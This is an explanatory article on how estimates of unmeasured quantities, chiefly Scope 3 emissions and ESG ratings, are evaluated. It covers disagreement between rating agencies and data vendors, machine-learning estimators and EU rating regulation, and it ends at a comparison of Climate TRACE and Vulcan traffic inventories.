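# Evaluating AI Estimates of Quantities That Nobody Directly Measures

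## What is estimated, how, and why there is nothing to check it against

Companies, governments and investors use many numbers that nobody measured directly. A supermarket chain publishes the greenhouse gases that its suppliers emitted. A fund manager buys a score for how well a mining company treats its workers and the land around its mines. A city reports the emissions of its traffic, and an employer reports the hours its staff saved by using AI. Each number comes from a procedure that uses recorded information, such as invoices, annual reports or satellite pictures, to estimate something that was not recorded. An *estimator* is any such procedure, whether a person with a spreadsheet or an AI system carries it out, and a *provider* is an organisation or model that supplies the results. AI has made such estimates cheap enough to produce for thousands of companies, buildings and jobs at a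 time.

The natural way to test an estimate is to compare it with a measured value. Whether this is possible depends on why nobody has measured the quantity.

Sometimes the quantity is physical but nobody measured it. For example, the gases emitted last year by the furnaces and lorries of a company's suppliers had a definite mass. Someone could in principle have measured it with an analyser on every chimney and exhaust pipe, but it is too late to do so now that the gas has dispersed.

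Other quantities are measured, but only late or for a few cases. A firm that did not publish its 2021 emissions may publish them in 2024. Nobody can observe how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, but a researcher can time people doing similar tasks without AI. Researchers can *back-test* estimates like these by comparing them with figures that arrived later or that someone withheld from the estimator.

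Some quantities have no value apart from a definition, such as a company's "environmental, social and governance quality" or a job's exposure to AI. One researcher might measure exposure as the share of the job's tasks that a current model could do in half the time, and another as the share that workers already hand over to a model. They would get different numbers, and neither would be mistaken. Researchers can check whether someone applied a definition correctly, or whether the score predicts something else of interest, such as later accidents or job losses. But no instrument, however good, could provide a true value to check the score against.

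### Emissions and emission factors

Corporate carbon accounting follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits itself, from its boilers, furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, mostly electricity. Scope 3 covers everything else along the supply chain and in the use of the company's products, which for a car maker includes emissions from the steel mill and from the petrol its customers burn. Accountants express all of these emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Scope 3 makes up the majority of most corporate footprints (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Scope3Trace*), and it is the part that companies know least about.

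A company can work out its Scope 1 emissions fairly closely from its fuel bills, because burning a litre of diesel releases a known amount of carbon. It doesn't have its suppliers' fuel bills, so it uses *emission factors*, which give the emissions to assume per unit of activity or spending. These factors are estimates too. According to *Parakeet*, a paper on choosing them automatically, they come from earlier life cycle assessments and are stored in databases. A life cycle assessment adds up a product's emissions from raw material to disposal.

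In an example with invented numbers, a manufacturer pays $100,000 for steel. Its database lists 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent per dollar spent on steel, so the estimate for the purchase is 100,000 kilograms, or 100 tonnes. The invoice also gives the steel's weight, 100 tonnes, and a second database lists 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of steel, so the estimate by weight is 200 tonnes.

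Neither calculation contains a mistake. The spend-based factor averages over everything the steel sector sells, from cheap reinforcing bar to expensive alloys, and treats a dollar of one like a dollar of the other. If the price of steel rises by half next year and the manufacturer buys the same amount, its spend-based estimate rises to 150 tonnes, though nothing physical has changed. The weight-based estimate stays at 200, which is an advantage, but its factor is still an average over mills, and a mill that melts scrap with clean electricity emits far less per tonne than one that smelts ore with coal. Stanford's *What most corporate carbon reports get wrong, and how to fix them* gives the example of soybeans. Beans from Iowa have a very different footprint from beans grown on cleared Amazon forest, and a single factor hides the difference.

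Companies could ask their suppliers for emissions figures, but few do so successfully. In September EcoVadis (2026), a company that rates suppliers on sustainability, announced its Carbon Action Report, produced with the consultancy Kearney. Of the more than 56,000 companies that EcoVadis assessed over the past year, only 4% used primary supplier data, meaning figures from the suppliers themselves, to calculate Scope 3 emissions. Most of the others used industry averages or reported no Scope 3 emissions at all, according to *Unreliable supplier data may cause companies to underestimate supply chain emissions* (Wright, 2026). The EcoVadis report also found that upstream emissions averaged 27 times a company's operational emissions (Tincello, *AI Eases Climate Reporting, but Human Oversight Remains*), so nearly all of a typical firm's footprint is estimated from industry averages.

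EcoVadis and Kearney also warned that firms with unreliable data may be underestimating their Scope 3 emissions by up to three times. This figure warrants more caution than the 4%. Hardly any of these firms has a measured footprint to compare against, so the threefold gap is presumably between two kinds of estimate. EcoVadis also has a commercial interest here, because it makes its money from assessing suppliers.

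AI may raise the share of emissions data that comes from suppliers. In a pilot at the disk-drive maker Western Digital, an AI agent handled the emails to suppliers. Tincello reports that the pilot tripled the share of measured data from the biggest suppliers and cut collection from about six months to four weeks. But even a supplier's own figure is usually a calculation. *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, a paper that presents a dataset of reported emissions, reports that companies following the Greenhouse Gas Protocol mostly multiply activity by emission factors and rarely measure directly. Such a figure still depends on an emission factor, but the supplier applies it instead of the customer.

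Scope 3 totals also depend on what each company counts. The Protocol lists 15 categories, from purchased goods to the use of sold products, and companies have a good deal of discretion over which to include. Dan Parks's op-ed *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (Sustainability Online, 2026) describes a company that includes commuting, business travel and purchased goods while a close competitor leaves several of them out. Such differences can change the totals greatly. Researchers at the University of Cologne used AI to extract more than 500 indicators from the reports of 600 listed European companies, and found that reported emissions rose by over 500% between 2014 and 2023. Wright's *Better reporting drives sharp rise in companies' emissions* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to companies disclosing more, so it does not show that these firms came to pollute six times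 as much.

### The terms of measurement, on one purchase of steel

Suppose the mill in the example had fitted analysers to its chimneys and everyone accepted the readings, which showed that the manufacturer's steel caused 180 tonnes of emissions. That figure is the *ground truth*, meaning the actual value of the quantity, obtained by a measurement that everyone accepts. Three providers who have not seen the readings estimate 90, 100 and 110 tonnes.

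The estimates lie close together, so their *reliability*, the degree to which parallel or repeated estimates agree with one another, is high. Their *validity*, the degree to which they capture the quantity they are supposed to capture, is poor, since all of them fall far short. It helps to split each estimate into parts:

estimate = ground truth + shared error + independent error

- 90 = 180 − 80 − 10
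- 100 = 180 − 80 + 0
- 110 = 180 − 80 + 10

The *independent error* is specific to each provider. One may have filed the purchase under a slightly different sector, and another may have used an old exchange rate. Averaging reduces this error, and here it happens to remove it entirely, leaving a mean of 100. The *shared error* is common to all the providers, perhaps because all three took a spend-based factor from the same database. The mean still contains all 80 tonnes of it, and so would the mean of thirty providers using that database.

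Usually there are no chimney readings, and the figures 90, 100 and 110 don't show whether the truth is 100. A buyer who wants a check might hire a consultant, who uses the same database and arrives at 105. That is a *reference value*, the figure that someone compares an estimate with, and it may itself be an estimate. Compared with it, the providers are off by 15, 5 and 5 tonnes and appear to be excellent. Almost all evidence about such numbers has this problem: estimators may agree because they are right, or because they used the same data and methods.

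Agreement can also be partial. If the providers had estimated emissions from two mills, they might all have ranked the same one as dirtier (*rank agreement*) but given very different tonnages for each (a lack of *level agreement*). Rank agreement is enough for an investor who wants to avoid the worst polluters, but a company that has to pay a carbon tariff by the tonne also needs level agreement.

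### How an ESG rating comes about

An ESG rating is a provider's score of a company's environmental, social and governance performance. The provider starts with *indicators*, which are single facts such as whether the company has a safety policy, how many workers were injured, or how much carbon it emits per dollar of sales. It uses these to score the company in a few categories, then weights and combines the category scores into one number or letter.

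Many indicators record documents. In EcoVadis' *80% of Tier 1 Suppliers Have No Process for Managing Sustainability Risks*, the rated companies score highest on labour and human rights, averaging 59.5, and the evidence given is that 80% have formal diversity policies and 78% have health and safety policies. A rater can easily verify a policy, but it is a weaker guide to whether people get hurt. When the same companies judge their own suppliers, 42% rely on unverified questionnaires and only 20% carry out on-site audits.

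A firm's rating depends on the weights as well as the facts. In an invented example, Firm A scores 80 on environment, 40 on social matters and 60 on governance, and Firm B scores 50, 70 and 60. A provider that gives environment half the weight and the other two a quarter each rates A at 65 and B at 57.5. A provider that gives social matters half the weight instead rates A at 55 and B at 62.5. The two providers accept the same facts but rank the firms in opposite order. No measurement could settle which provider is right, because the weights reflect what each thinks is important. Real providers also differ in which indicators they choose and how they score them, and their ratings of the same company often diverge.

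Without a ground truth, even simple patterns are hard to interpret. Companies that completed their first EcoVadis rating in 2025 scored 51.5 on average, those with a second rating or more scored 59.9, and those in the network for ten years or longer scored 63.2. EcoVadis attributes the higher scores to sustained investment in sustainability practices, which may be right. But companies may also learn which documents the raters look for, or those with poor scores may stop renewing, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

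### Where AI enters

One use of AI is to estimate emissions for firms that report none. The traditional method multiplies a firm's revenue or number of employees by its industry's average emissions per dollar of revenue or per employee. According to *Bridging the SME reporting gap*, a paper on small and medium-sized firms, this ignores differences between firms in the same industry, and larger firms skew the averages. The claim that smaller firms cause about half of British business emissions is nonetheless based on estimates of this sort. A more refined method, which *Engineering Carbon Credits Towards A Responsible FinTech Era* (2025) attributes to the ratings company MSCI, combines a firm's own past disclosures with its industry's emissions intensity to estimate the years it did not report.

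Machine-learning models replace the fixed multiplication with a relationship learned from firms that do report. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GHGbench*, tested a range of them on some 32,000 annual records from about 12,000 companies. They measured R², the share of the variation in the reference values that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Revenue times a sector factor reached 0.22. The best models, which used each firm's revenue, staff numbers and other financial figures, reached about 0.88 for Scopes 1 and 2 together and 0.69 for Scope 3.

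This is a large improvement, but the reference values are the companies' own disclosures, which for Scope 3 are mostly calculated from emission factors. A model that reproduces them well has learned how companies calculate, errors included. Duan and colleagues also scored the predictions on a logarithmic scale, which rewards getting a firm's rough size right, and revenue was the strongest single predictor. When they tested on a region of the world left out of the training data, the best score was 0.51. That score is perhaps more relevant, since in practice people apply these models to firms that differ from the ones that report.

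Researchers use language models for a different task, extracting already published figures from reports. In Zheng and colleagues' system, a language model finds the pages that mention emissions and reconstructs the tables, and ordinary code then parses the numbers and checks each one against the text of the report. Changing the model made little difference, with three model families scoring within 0.02 of one another on F1, which penalises both missed and spurious figures. Letting several AI agents discuss the results freely made the results worse, because the agents repeatedly overwrote correct values. A simpler system in *ESGBench* (2025) struggled with emission figures and tables.

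Researchers can score extraction precisely because they can check each extracted number against the page. The score measures whether the number was copied correctly, not whether the company's number was accurate. Even the test of copying can be unreliable. *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* treats agreement between two non-experts as a gold standard, but could not determine how far the annotators had tended to confirm what the language model or the previous annotator had entered. If they confirmed the model's mistakes, the gold standard would contain the same errors.

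For ESG text, the right answer is a matter of definition. In *ESG-Kor*, Lee, Son and Kim (2026) had people label 118,946 sentences from Korean sustainability reports as environmental, social or governance information, following rules set by rating agencies. A high score on these labels means that a model has learned the agencies' rules, but it is not evidence about which companies behave well.

Language models also match purchases to emission factors. A spend-based inventory requires assigning every product to one of more than 1,000 industry sectors. In *CaML*, Balaji, Vunnava and colleagues automated this by comparing the wording of product and sector descriptions, with an average error of 22%. *Parakeet* uses a language model to recommend factors and explain its choice, and its first suggestion was right 88.4% of the time on average. Both results measure the matching, so in the steel example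 a model could pick the correct spend-based factor every time and still estimate 100 tonnes for a purchase that caused 180.

Finally, image models infer activity from satellite pictures. Duan and colleagues tried this on buildings, with records from 26 metropolitan areas in the United States, Australia and Singapore. Their best model, using floor area, location and similar facts, reached an R² of 0.48 for buildings it had not seen. In cities they had not seen, the decision-tree models fell to averages between 0.03 and 0.13. Adding features that an image model extracted from satellite pictures did not help in familiar cities. In new cities, it raised one model's average from 0.05 to about 0.13, a real gain but still a poor prediction. Satellite pictures show the roof, the density of the neighbourhood and the vegetation, but not how long the heating runs or how many people work inside.

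Estimates for whole cities rely on reference data with known gaps. *Predicting European cities' climate mitigation performance using machine learning* describes a model trained on the self-reported inventories of 6,200 cities. Those inventories cover only the sectors that local authorities can influence, and they leave out industrial plants that fall under the EU's emissions trading system. A model trained on them learns to leave out those plants too, and the omission would count as accurate in a test against other cities' inventories.

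## Comparisons between providers of ESG ratings

When nobody can measure a quantity, the easiest way to check an estimate is to compare it with another provider's. ESG ratings suit this check because several agencies rate the same firms every year. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) is the most detailed comparison so far. It uses ratings and their underlying indicators from six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) to compare the 924 firms that all six rated in 2014.

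They rescaled each agency's ratings to an average of 0 and the same spread, then calculated the correlation between every pair of agencies. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The average was about the same for environmental scores alone (0.53) but lower for social scores (0.42) and governance scores (0.30). Krippendorff's alpha, which expresses the reliability of all six agencies in one number, was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions. A firm in Sustainalytics' top tenth could therefore be below average for another agency.

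Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, correlate at about 0.99. Credit agencies all estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow mature reporting standards. ESG agencies have neither advantage. However, agreement between credit agencies doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main agencies gave top ratings to many of the same mortgage securities, which they later downgraded to junk.

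### Where the disagreement comes from

Each agency divides ESG performance in its own way. Refinitiv had 282 indicators and Moody's ESG had 38. To compare the agencies, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators from the six agencies into 64 categories by the attribute each one describes. The water category, for example, holds eleven indicators, including Refinitiv's on water recycling and MSCI's on managing water stress. Indicators with no counterpart at another agency stayed separate.

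The researchers averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced the agency's final ratings from its category scores. A weighted sum fit the ratings well, with an R² ranging from 0.79 for MSCI to 0.99 for KLD.

Using the scores and weights, they could divide the gap between two ratings into three parts. *Scope* divergence occurs when one agency counts a category that the other leaves out. *Measurement* divergence occurs when both count a category but score the firm differently on it, and *weight* divergence when they give the category different importance. In the invented example below, agencies A and B rate the same mining company, and a score of 0 means an average firm.

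| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lobbying | 1 | 0.2 | not covered | none |
| Taxes | not covered | none | −1 | 0.2 |

A's rating is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. B's rating is −0.2, all of it from taxes. The gap of 1.2 divides as follows:

- Scope: lobbying adds 0.2 to A's rating, and taxes subtract 0.2 from B's. Together they account for 0.4 of the gap.
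- Measurement: to compare only the scores, apply the same weights to both agencies, here the midpoints of 0.5 for water and 0.3 for safety. A's scores then give 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.7 and B's give 0, a difference of 0.7.
- Weight: with its own weights, A gets 0.8 from water and safety instead of 0.7. B gets 0 either way. That leaves 0.1.

Berg and colleagues did this for every firm and every pair of agencies, except that they estimated the common weights statistically instead of taking midpoints. On average, measurement contributed 56% of the variation in the gaps across firms, scope 38% and weight 6%. Different weights explain little of the disagreement between real agencies, although they can reverse the order of two firms.

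Measurement's share of the divergence varied a good deal between pairs of ratings. It was 79% for Moody's ESG and Refinitiv, but only 17% for KLD and MSCI. MSCI owns KLD, and the researchers think the two ratings draw on very similar data, so their agreement on measurement is little evidence that either is accurate.

The percentages also depend on how broad the categories are. Most agencies don't share their raw data, so the researchers couldn't match indicators in the same units. If they had required identical indicators, they would have found no overlap, and scope would have explained all of the disagreement between ratings. With a coarser set of 26 categories from an accounting standards body, measurement's share rose to 60%. With a different decomposition method, scope contributed as much as measurement, and weight still contributed little. The small share for weight therefore seems fairly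 secure, but measurement's lead over scope seems less so.

### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scores a firm well in one category tends to score it well in others. They call this the *rater effect*, and psychologists know it as the halo effect.

To measure how much an agency's view of a firm affects its scores, they pooled the scores from the categories that the agencies have in common and calculated how much of the variation they could explain. Knowing which firm a score belonged to explained 22%, and also knowing which agency had rated that firm raised this to 38%. When they included the firm's typical score in each category, they could explain 47% without the agency and 62% with it. So the agency's view of a firm accounts for 15 to 16% of the variation. This can't just reflect good firms doing well at everything, because the calculation already allows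 for the firm.

The researchers did not establish the cause but suggest several possible ones. Agencies may assign analysts to firms rather than topics, so an analyst's general impression of a firm affects all its scores. Some agencies make it impossible for a firm to score well on a question it left blank, whatever its actual performance, and a firm that leaves one question blank may leave many blank. Agencies may also have commercial reasons to favour some firms, though the researchers leave this to future work.

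Whatever the cause, averaging over more categories from one agency won't remove the effect, because the same impression affects all of them. Averaging over several agencies would remove it if their impressions were independent. Berg and colleagues doubt that investors can rely on this, because the discrepancies are not random. For example, a large company with a big sustainability department can answer every agency's questionnaire in full. All the agencies might then overrate it, and the shared error would look like agreement.

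### Error or difference of opinion

Some of the disagreement must be error. Public records show whether a company belongs to the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary sustainability initiative, and whether its chief executive also chairs the board. Yet data from the two agencies that recorded these facts had a correlation of 0.92 for membership and only 0.59 for the chief executive's role. On lobbying and indigenous rights, some pairs of agencies had negatively correlated ratings, so firms that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Agencies would presumably make fewer such errors if companies had to publish these facts in a standard form.

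Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weight legitimate, and perhaps desirable, because buyers of ratings also have different values. They regard measurement divergence as the real problem. But not all measurement divergence is error. One agency might judge safety by whether a firm has a safety policy and another by its injury rate, and both might have their facts right. The 56% attributed to measurement mixes factual mistakes with defensible choices of indicator, and the decomposition can't separate them.

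Some critics want regulators to standardise the ratings themselves. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against this in *The Signal in the Noise*, partly because majority voting may not settle how to weight the issues. Suppose one investor ranks climate above labour rights above corruption, another ranks labour rights above corruption above climate, and a third ranks corruption above climate above labour rights. If they vote on each pair, climate beats labour rights, labour rights beat corruption, and corruption beats climate. The votes give no consistent order of importance, so a regulator could not call any weighting the public's own.

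They also argue that a standard would lock in an imperfect measure. Companies would learn to manipulate it, and agencies would have little reason to improve it. If regulators judged discrimination by the share of minority employees in management, for instance, a company could reach the target and still treat those employees badly. The weighted sums that agencies now use are also flawed. A firm that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ employees averages 40, and could keep that average by treating women worse and LGBTQ+ employees better. Most people would reject that trade, but a fixed standard would discourage the research needed to find a better rule.

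They also reject *The Economist*'s 2022 proposal to drop most of ESG and rate firms on carbon emissions alone, because emissions figures are often estimates too. In the widely used Trucost database, the provider had estimated 80% of the Scope 1 and 2 figures and about 95% of the Scope 3 figures.

They instead recommend that regulators standardise what companies disclose and require agencies to reveal their methods and report their scores in a common set of categories. Agencies would then compete on the quality of their measurement, and the remaining disagreement would be about opinions, not facts. In *Aggregate Confusion*, a later article with the same title as the 2022 paper, Berg (2025) adds that, unlike credit ratings, ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, so some divergence will persist.

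The voting argument is convincing about weights, but weights account for only 6% of the divergence. For measurement, the case depends on competition, which improves quality only if buyers can tell good measurement from bad. They can do this for facts on the public record but not for most of what goes into a rating, and they may choose an agency for its price or coverage. Still, the warning about standardisation seems right. If a regulator imposed one method, the correlations would rise towards 1 without anyone learning more about the firms.

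### Using one rater to correct another

Berg and colleagues' 2023 article also describes a way to get more out of ratings that disagree. It treats each rating as a noisy signal:

rating = true ESG performance + noise

The researchers wanted to know whether firms with better ESG performance have higher stock returns. Noise in the ratings makes this relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose that true performance has a variance of 4 across firms, that the noise in an agency's ratings has a variance of 6, and that each extra point of true performance raises a firm's return by 1 percentage point. A regression of returns on ratings will give an estimated effect of only 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4 points, because 60% of the variation in ratings is noise.

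A second agency can correct this. The researcher predicts the first agency's ratings from the second's and then relates returns to the predicted ratings. This technique is called *instrumental variables*. With one instrument and no other factors, it amounts to:

estimated effect = covariance of returns with rating 2 / covariance of rating 1 with rating 2

If the two agencies' noise is independent, the ratings vary together only because both contain true performance. Both covariances are then 4, and the estimate is 1, which is correct.

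Berg and colleagues corrected each agency's ESG ratings for noise using ratings from up to seven other agencies, and controlled for industry, time and a range of financial variables. After this correction, the estimated effect of ESG scores on returns more than doubled and became statistically significant. They estimated that noise makes up more than 60% of the total score, but concluded that the ratings still contain a real signal.

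The method assumes that the agencies' errors are uncorrelated. If 2 of the 6 units of noise are common to both agencies, perhaps because both give firms credit for publishing long reports, the covariance between the ratings is 6 and the estimated effect is 4/6, or about 0.67. The researcher would mistake the shared error for performance and put the noise at 40% of the variation when it is really 60%.

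A second complication is that investors use the ratings. If they buy shares in firms that all the agencies rate highly, returns may also respond to errors the agencies share, and the corrected relationship could be strong even if the agencies had only measured the length of reports. So the result is good evidence that the ratings have something in common, but weaker evidence that this is ESG performance. Comparing ratings with later events, such as accidents or fines, is a separate test.

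### Training a model on one provider's ratings

Developers who train AI systems to produce ESG ratings usually take their training examples from a rating agency. Yang and Chen (2026), in *ESGLens*, built such a system using about 300 corporate reports for the 2022 fiscal year. For each of five environmental reporting guidelines, the system retrieves the 20 most relevant passages from a report, and a language model summarises them. The system then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small neural network learns to use these to predict the score that the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which now owns Refinitiv, gave the company.

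The best version correlated at 0.48 with LSEG's scores, accounting for about 23% of their variation. Two older language models, used in place of OpenAI's to represent the summaries, reached only 0.16 and 0.17. Yang and Chen attribute the modest result to the small dataset and the use of only environmental information.

LSEG's scores, which they call "ground-truth", are reference values, many of which other agencies would dispute. The correlation of 0.48 is not much below the average of 0.54 between professional agencies, though that average comes from different firms and a different year. If the system had copied LSEG perfectly, it would also have copied LSEG's choices, including the rule that a yes-or-no question scores 0 when the data are missing. If it had corrected a mistake by LSEG, its measured accuracy would have fallen. Someone could train the same system on MSCI's ratings and also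 report high accuracy, and the two versions would disagree about as much as LSEG and MSCI do.

Yang and Chen also checked ten statements that the system extracted from one company's report and confirmed eight. The other two were nearly word-for-word copies of examples in the prompt, with false page numbers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) governs agencies that sell ESG ratings in the EU. It has applied since 2 July 2026, and agencies that already operated there had until 2 November to apply for authorisation, according to the law firm Linklaters. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them directly and has 90 working days to decide on a complete application, so agencies that applied near the deadline can expect an answer in 2027. Small agencies can register under lighter rules for up to three years. Britain will require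 authorisation from June 2028, under rules described in Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

The EU rules mostly cover transparency and conflicts of interest. An agency must publish an overview of its methods and data sources, including how it estimates missing inputs. If it combines environmental, social and governance scores into one rating, it must disclose the weights. It may not sell consulting to companies or investors, and it must state that its ratings are its own opinion. These requirements come close to what Berg and colleagues recommended, except that agencies can still choose their own categories.

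The regulation sets no required level of accuracy for ESG ratings. Rating agencies must use methods that are "rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification" and review them every year, but one article expressly bars interference with the content of ratings or with methodologies. The EU's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies goes further by requiring them to validate their methods against historical experience, including by back-testing. Credit rating agencies can do this because it eventually becomes clear whether a borrower has defaulted.

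The closest thing to a check on accuracy is the rated company's right to point out factual errors before an agency issues its first rating. The agency must give the company at least two full working days' notice, and the company can ask to see the data. This should catch some mistakes like those the agencies made about chief executives. But companies have little reason to report errors in their own favour, so the corrections will probably raise ratings more often than lower them.

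## Comparisons between inventories of greenhouse gas emissions

Emissions inventories leave less room than ESG ratings for disagreement about what matters, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every database. If two inventories give very different figures for one company, either they count different activities or at least one is wrong.

Data vendors mostly agree on the emissions that a company produces itself. *Corporate carbon emissions data for equity and bond portfolios* cites three earlier comparisons, of six, four and three vendors, that all found high consistency for direct emissions. Companies can calculate these emissions fairly accurately, and vendors often copy the published figure. Vendors agree less on Scope 3 emissions.

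### Three vendors' figures for the same companies

*Scope 3 emissions* (Nguyen, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues, 2023) compared the totals sold by Bloomberg, Refinitiv and ISS, a company that advises institutional investors. The comparison used 6,725 observations, each for one company in one year between 2013 and 2019, for which all three vendors had a figure. Two figures counted as identical if they were within 1% of each other. The table gives the results for two of the three pairs. The results for the third pair, Refinitiv and ISS, were almost the same as those for Bloomberg and ISS.

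| | Bloomberg and Refinitiv | Bloomberg and ISS |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 68% | 0% |
| Within 20% of each other | 84% | 5% |
| Same tenth of the emissions ranking | 82% | 22% |
| Same or neighbouring tenth | 95% | 53% |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Bloomberg and Refinitiv both collect the totals that companies publish, but their figures don't always match. A company may publish one total in its annual report, send another to CDP (a non-profit organisation that collects environmental disclosures) and revise both a year later. Vendors may pick different documents or update their data at different times. Refinitiv's owner, LSEG (2025), has a proprietary algorithm for choosing between figures when a company has published several. Most mismatches are small, and neither vendor's figures are consistently higher. The average gap was 4% after Nguyen and colleagues excluded the most extreme values.

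The gap between ISS and Bloomberg averaged 111% on the same measure, and ISS's figures were systematically higher. If the vendors had ranked companies at random, they would have put 10% in the same tenth and 28% in the same or a neighbouring tenth. ISS and Bloomberg agreed more often than that, but a low-carbon fund that picked the cleanest companies from ISS's data would still own quite different shares from one that used Bloomberg's.

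The correlations are a poor guide to how often the figures match. The 2022 working paper *Scope 3 Emissions* (Nguyen, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues) reports yearly results for Bloomberg and Refinitiv. The correlation between them fell from 0.99 in 2014 to 0.86 in 2015 and was back at 0.99 by 2018, while the share of identical figures stayed between 67% and 70% throughout. A correlation of raw tonnages depends heavily on the few largest emitters, so a discrepancy at one oil company can probably move it more than hundreds of discrepancies at smaller emitters.

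ISS diverges most because it discards the Scope 3 totals that companies report and uses its own estimates instead. For emissions further up the supply chain, it uses an *input-output model*. The model combines national statistics on what each industry buys from the others with each industry's emissions to calculate the emissions behind a dollar of an industry's output, so the result is again an industry average. ISS bases its estimates of emissions from products after sale on life cycle assessments.

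### What companies leave out

ISS's figures may be higher partly because the published ones are incomplete. In Bloomberg's data, companies reported an average of 3.75 of the 15 Scope 3 categories between 2010 and 2019. The average rose from 1.7 to 4.7 over that period, but companies tended to report the easy categories first. About 84% reported business travel, which made up less than 1% of the total, while only 18% reported the use of the products they sold, which made up as much as 66% of the total. A firm can calculate its business travel from tickets and receipts, but a car maker has to make assumptions about how far its customers will drive over the next fifteen years.

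Nguyen and colleagues used each industry's median emissions per dollar of revenue to estimate emissions in the categories that companies had left out. This raised the estimate of total Scope 3 emissions by 44%. The working paper had put the increase at 60%, so the result is evidently sensitive to the details. It also relies on the companies that disclose being typical of those that don't, and for some categories very few disclose.

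Agreement between Bloomberg and Refinitiv may show only that both copied the same company report, which can omit most of the company's emissions. Suppose a car maker reports 40,000 tonnes from flights and commuting but leaves out the 30 million tonnes that its cars will emit on the road. Bloomberg and Refinitiv would both record 40,000 tonnes. ISS, which models emissions across the whole value chain, might estimate 22 million tonnes, which is fairly close to the true total.

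That doesn't make ISS reliable in general. Trucost also models Scope 3 emissions, and an earlier study by Busch and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found a correlation of only 0.16 between Trucost's totals and those of ISS. Some of this gap exists because Trucost sells estimates only for the supply chain, not for the use of products. But models also give different estimates of the same emissions. *The importance of multiregional accounting for corporate carbon emissions* estimated the upstream emissions of 5,450 companies at 12.2 billion tonnes with a model that treats every supplier as American, and at 14.1 billion with one that distinguishes between countries. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to predict the missing figures with machine learning, but the errors were large.

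According to research LSEG published in 2024, 45% of companies report some Scope 3 emissions, but only 20% report the categories that matter most in their sector.

### Reported figures against modelled ones

In 2025 the London data company Carbon Responsible compared input-output estimates with the verified 2023 emissions of a sample of FTSE 100 companies. The investment magazine IPE reported that the estimates were out by "up to 2,480%", which is the largest error in the sample, not the typical one. Carbon Responsible was also promoting its own AI estimator, Ada, which it tested on the same companies, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Carbon accounting models overestimate Scope 3 emissions by up to 2,480%*.

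The larger difficulty is the reference value. Verified Scope 3 figures have generally been calculated by the company and checked by an auditor, not measured. If a company leaves out emissions from the use of its products and the auditor accepts that boundary, an AI estimate that includes them will look far too high.

Researchers can also reverse this comparison. MIT's *Understanding the Accuracy of Corporate Scope 3 Emissions Reporting*, a research project that uses CDP data, treats the input-output model's estimates as the expected values and asks whether companies' reports are becoming more accurate. If a report and the model disagreed, Carbon Responsible would treat the gap as evidence of error in the model, while the MIT researchers would treat it as evidence of error in the report. Each could be right about different companies. *Landscape of research on accounting scope 3 emissions*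 (2026), a literature review, notes that missing data on trade between firms leads to underestimates, while complicated supply chains lead to overestimates because the same emissions are counted twice.

Another approach is to compare a company's figures with its own figures from other years. In 2025 the Berlin climate technology company ctrl+s and researchers at the University of St Gallen did this for 62 European companies, using five years of disclosures to CDP starting in 2018. All 62 had committed to emissions targets, so they were presumably among the more careful reporters. Every company's figures swung widely, according to Trellis' *Volatile company carbon footprints skew Scope 3 estimates, study finds* (2025). The total for the electronics company Philips nearly doubled in one year, then fell below its original level the next.

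The team has not yet established the causes. Moritz Nill, the chief executive of ctrl+s, told Trellis that the causes were certainly not specific measures to cut emissions, which he would expect to change a footprint by about 2% a year. A company's total can also change when it buys or sells a subsidiary, drops a product line or changes its accounting methods.

The swings also affect customers' inventories, because some companies calculate their Scope 3 emissions from their suppliers' totals. If a supplier reports 1 million tonnes and sells 2% of its output to one customer, that customer's share is 20,000 tonnes. If the supplier starts counting a category it used to omit and its total doubles, the customer's share doubles too, though the goods are the same. Nill recommends that customers keep using emission factors and adjust them for specific measures their suppliers have taken. His company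 may benefit from that advice, but the instability is a good reason not to treat a supplier's total as a measurement.

### Two inventories of city traffic

One recent dispute is about emissions from cars and lorries. Climate TRACE, a coalition co-founded by former US vice president Al Gore, uses satellites and machine learning to estimate emissions worldwide, including those from traffic in individual cities. Kevin Gurney of Northern Arizona University runs Vulcan, a detailed inventory of US emissions based on government data. In May, Gurney, Aslam and Dass (2026) compared the two inventories' estimates of vehicle emissions in *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* and found large differences.

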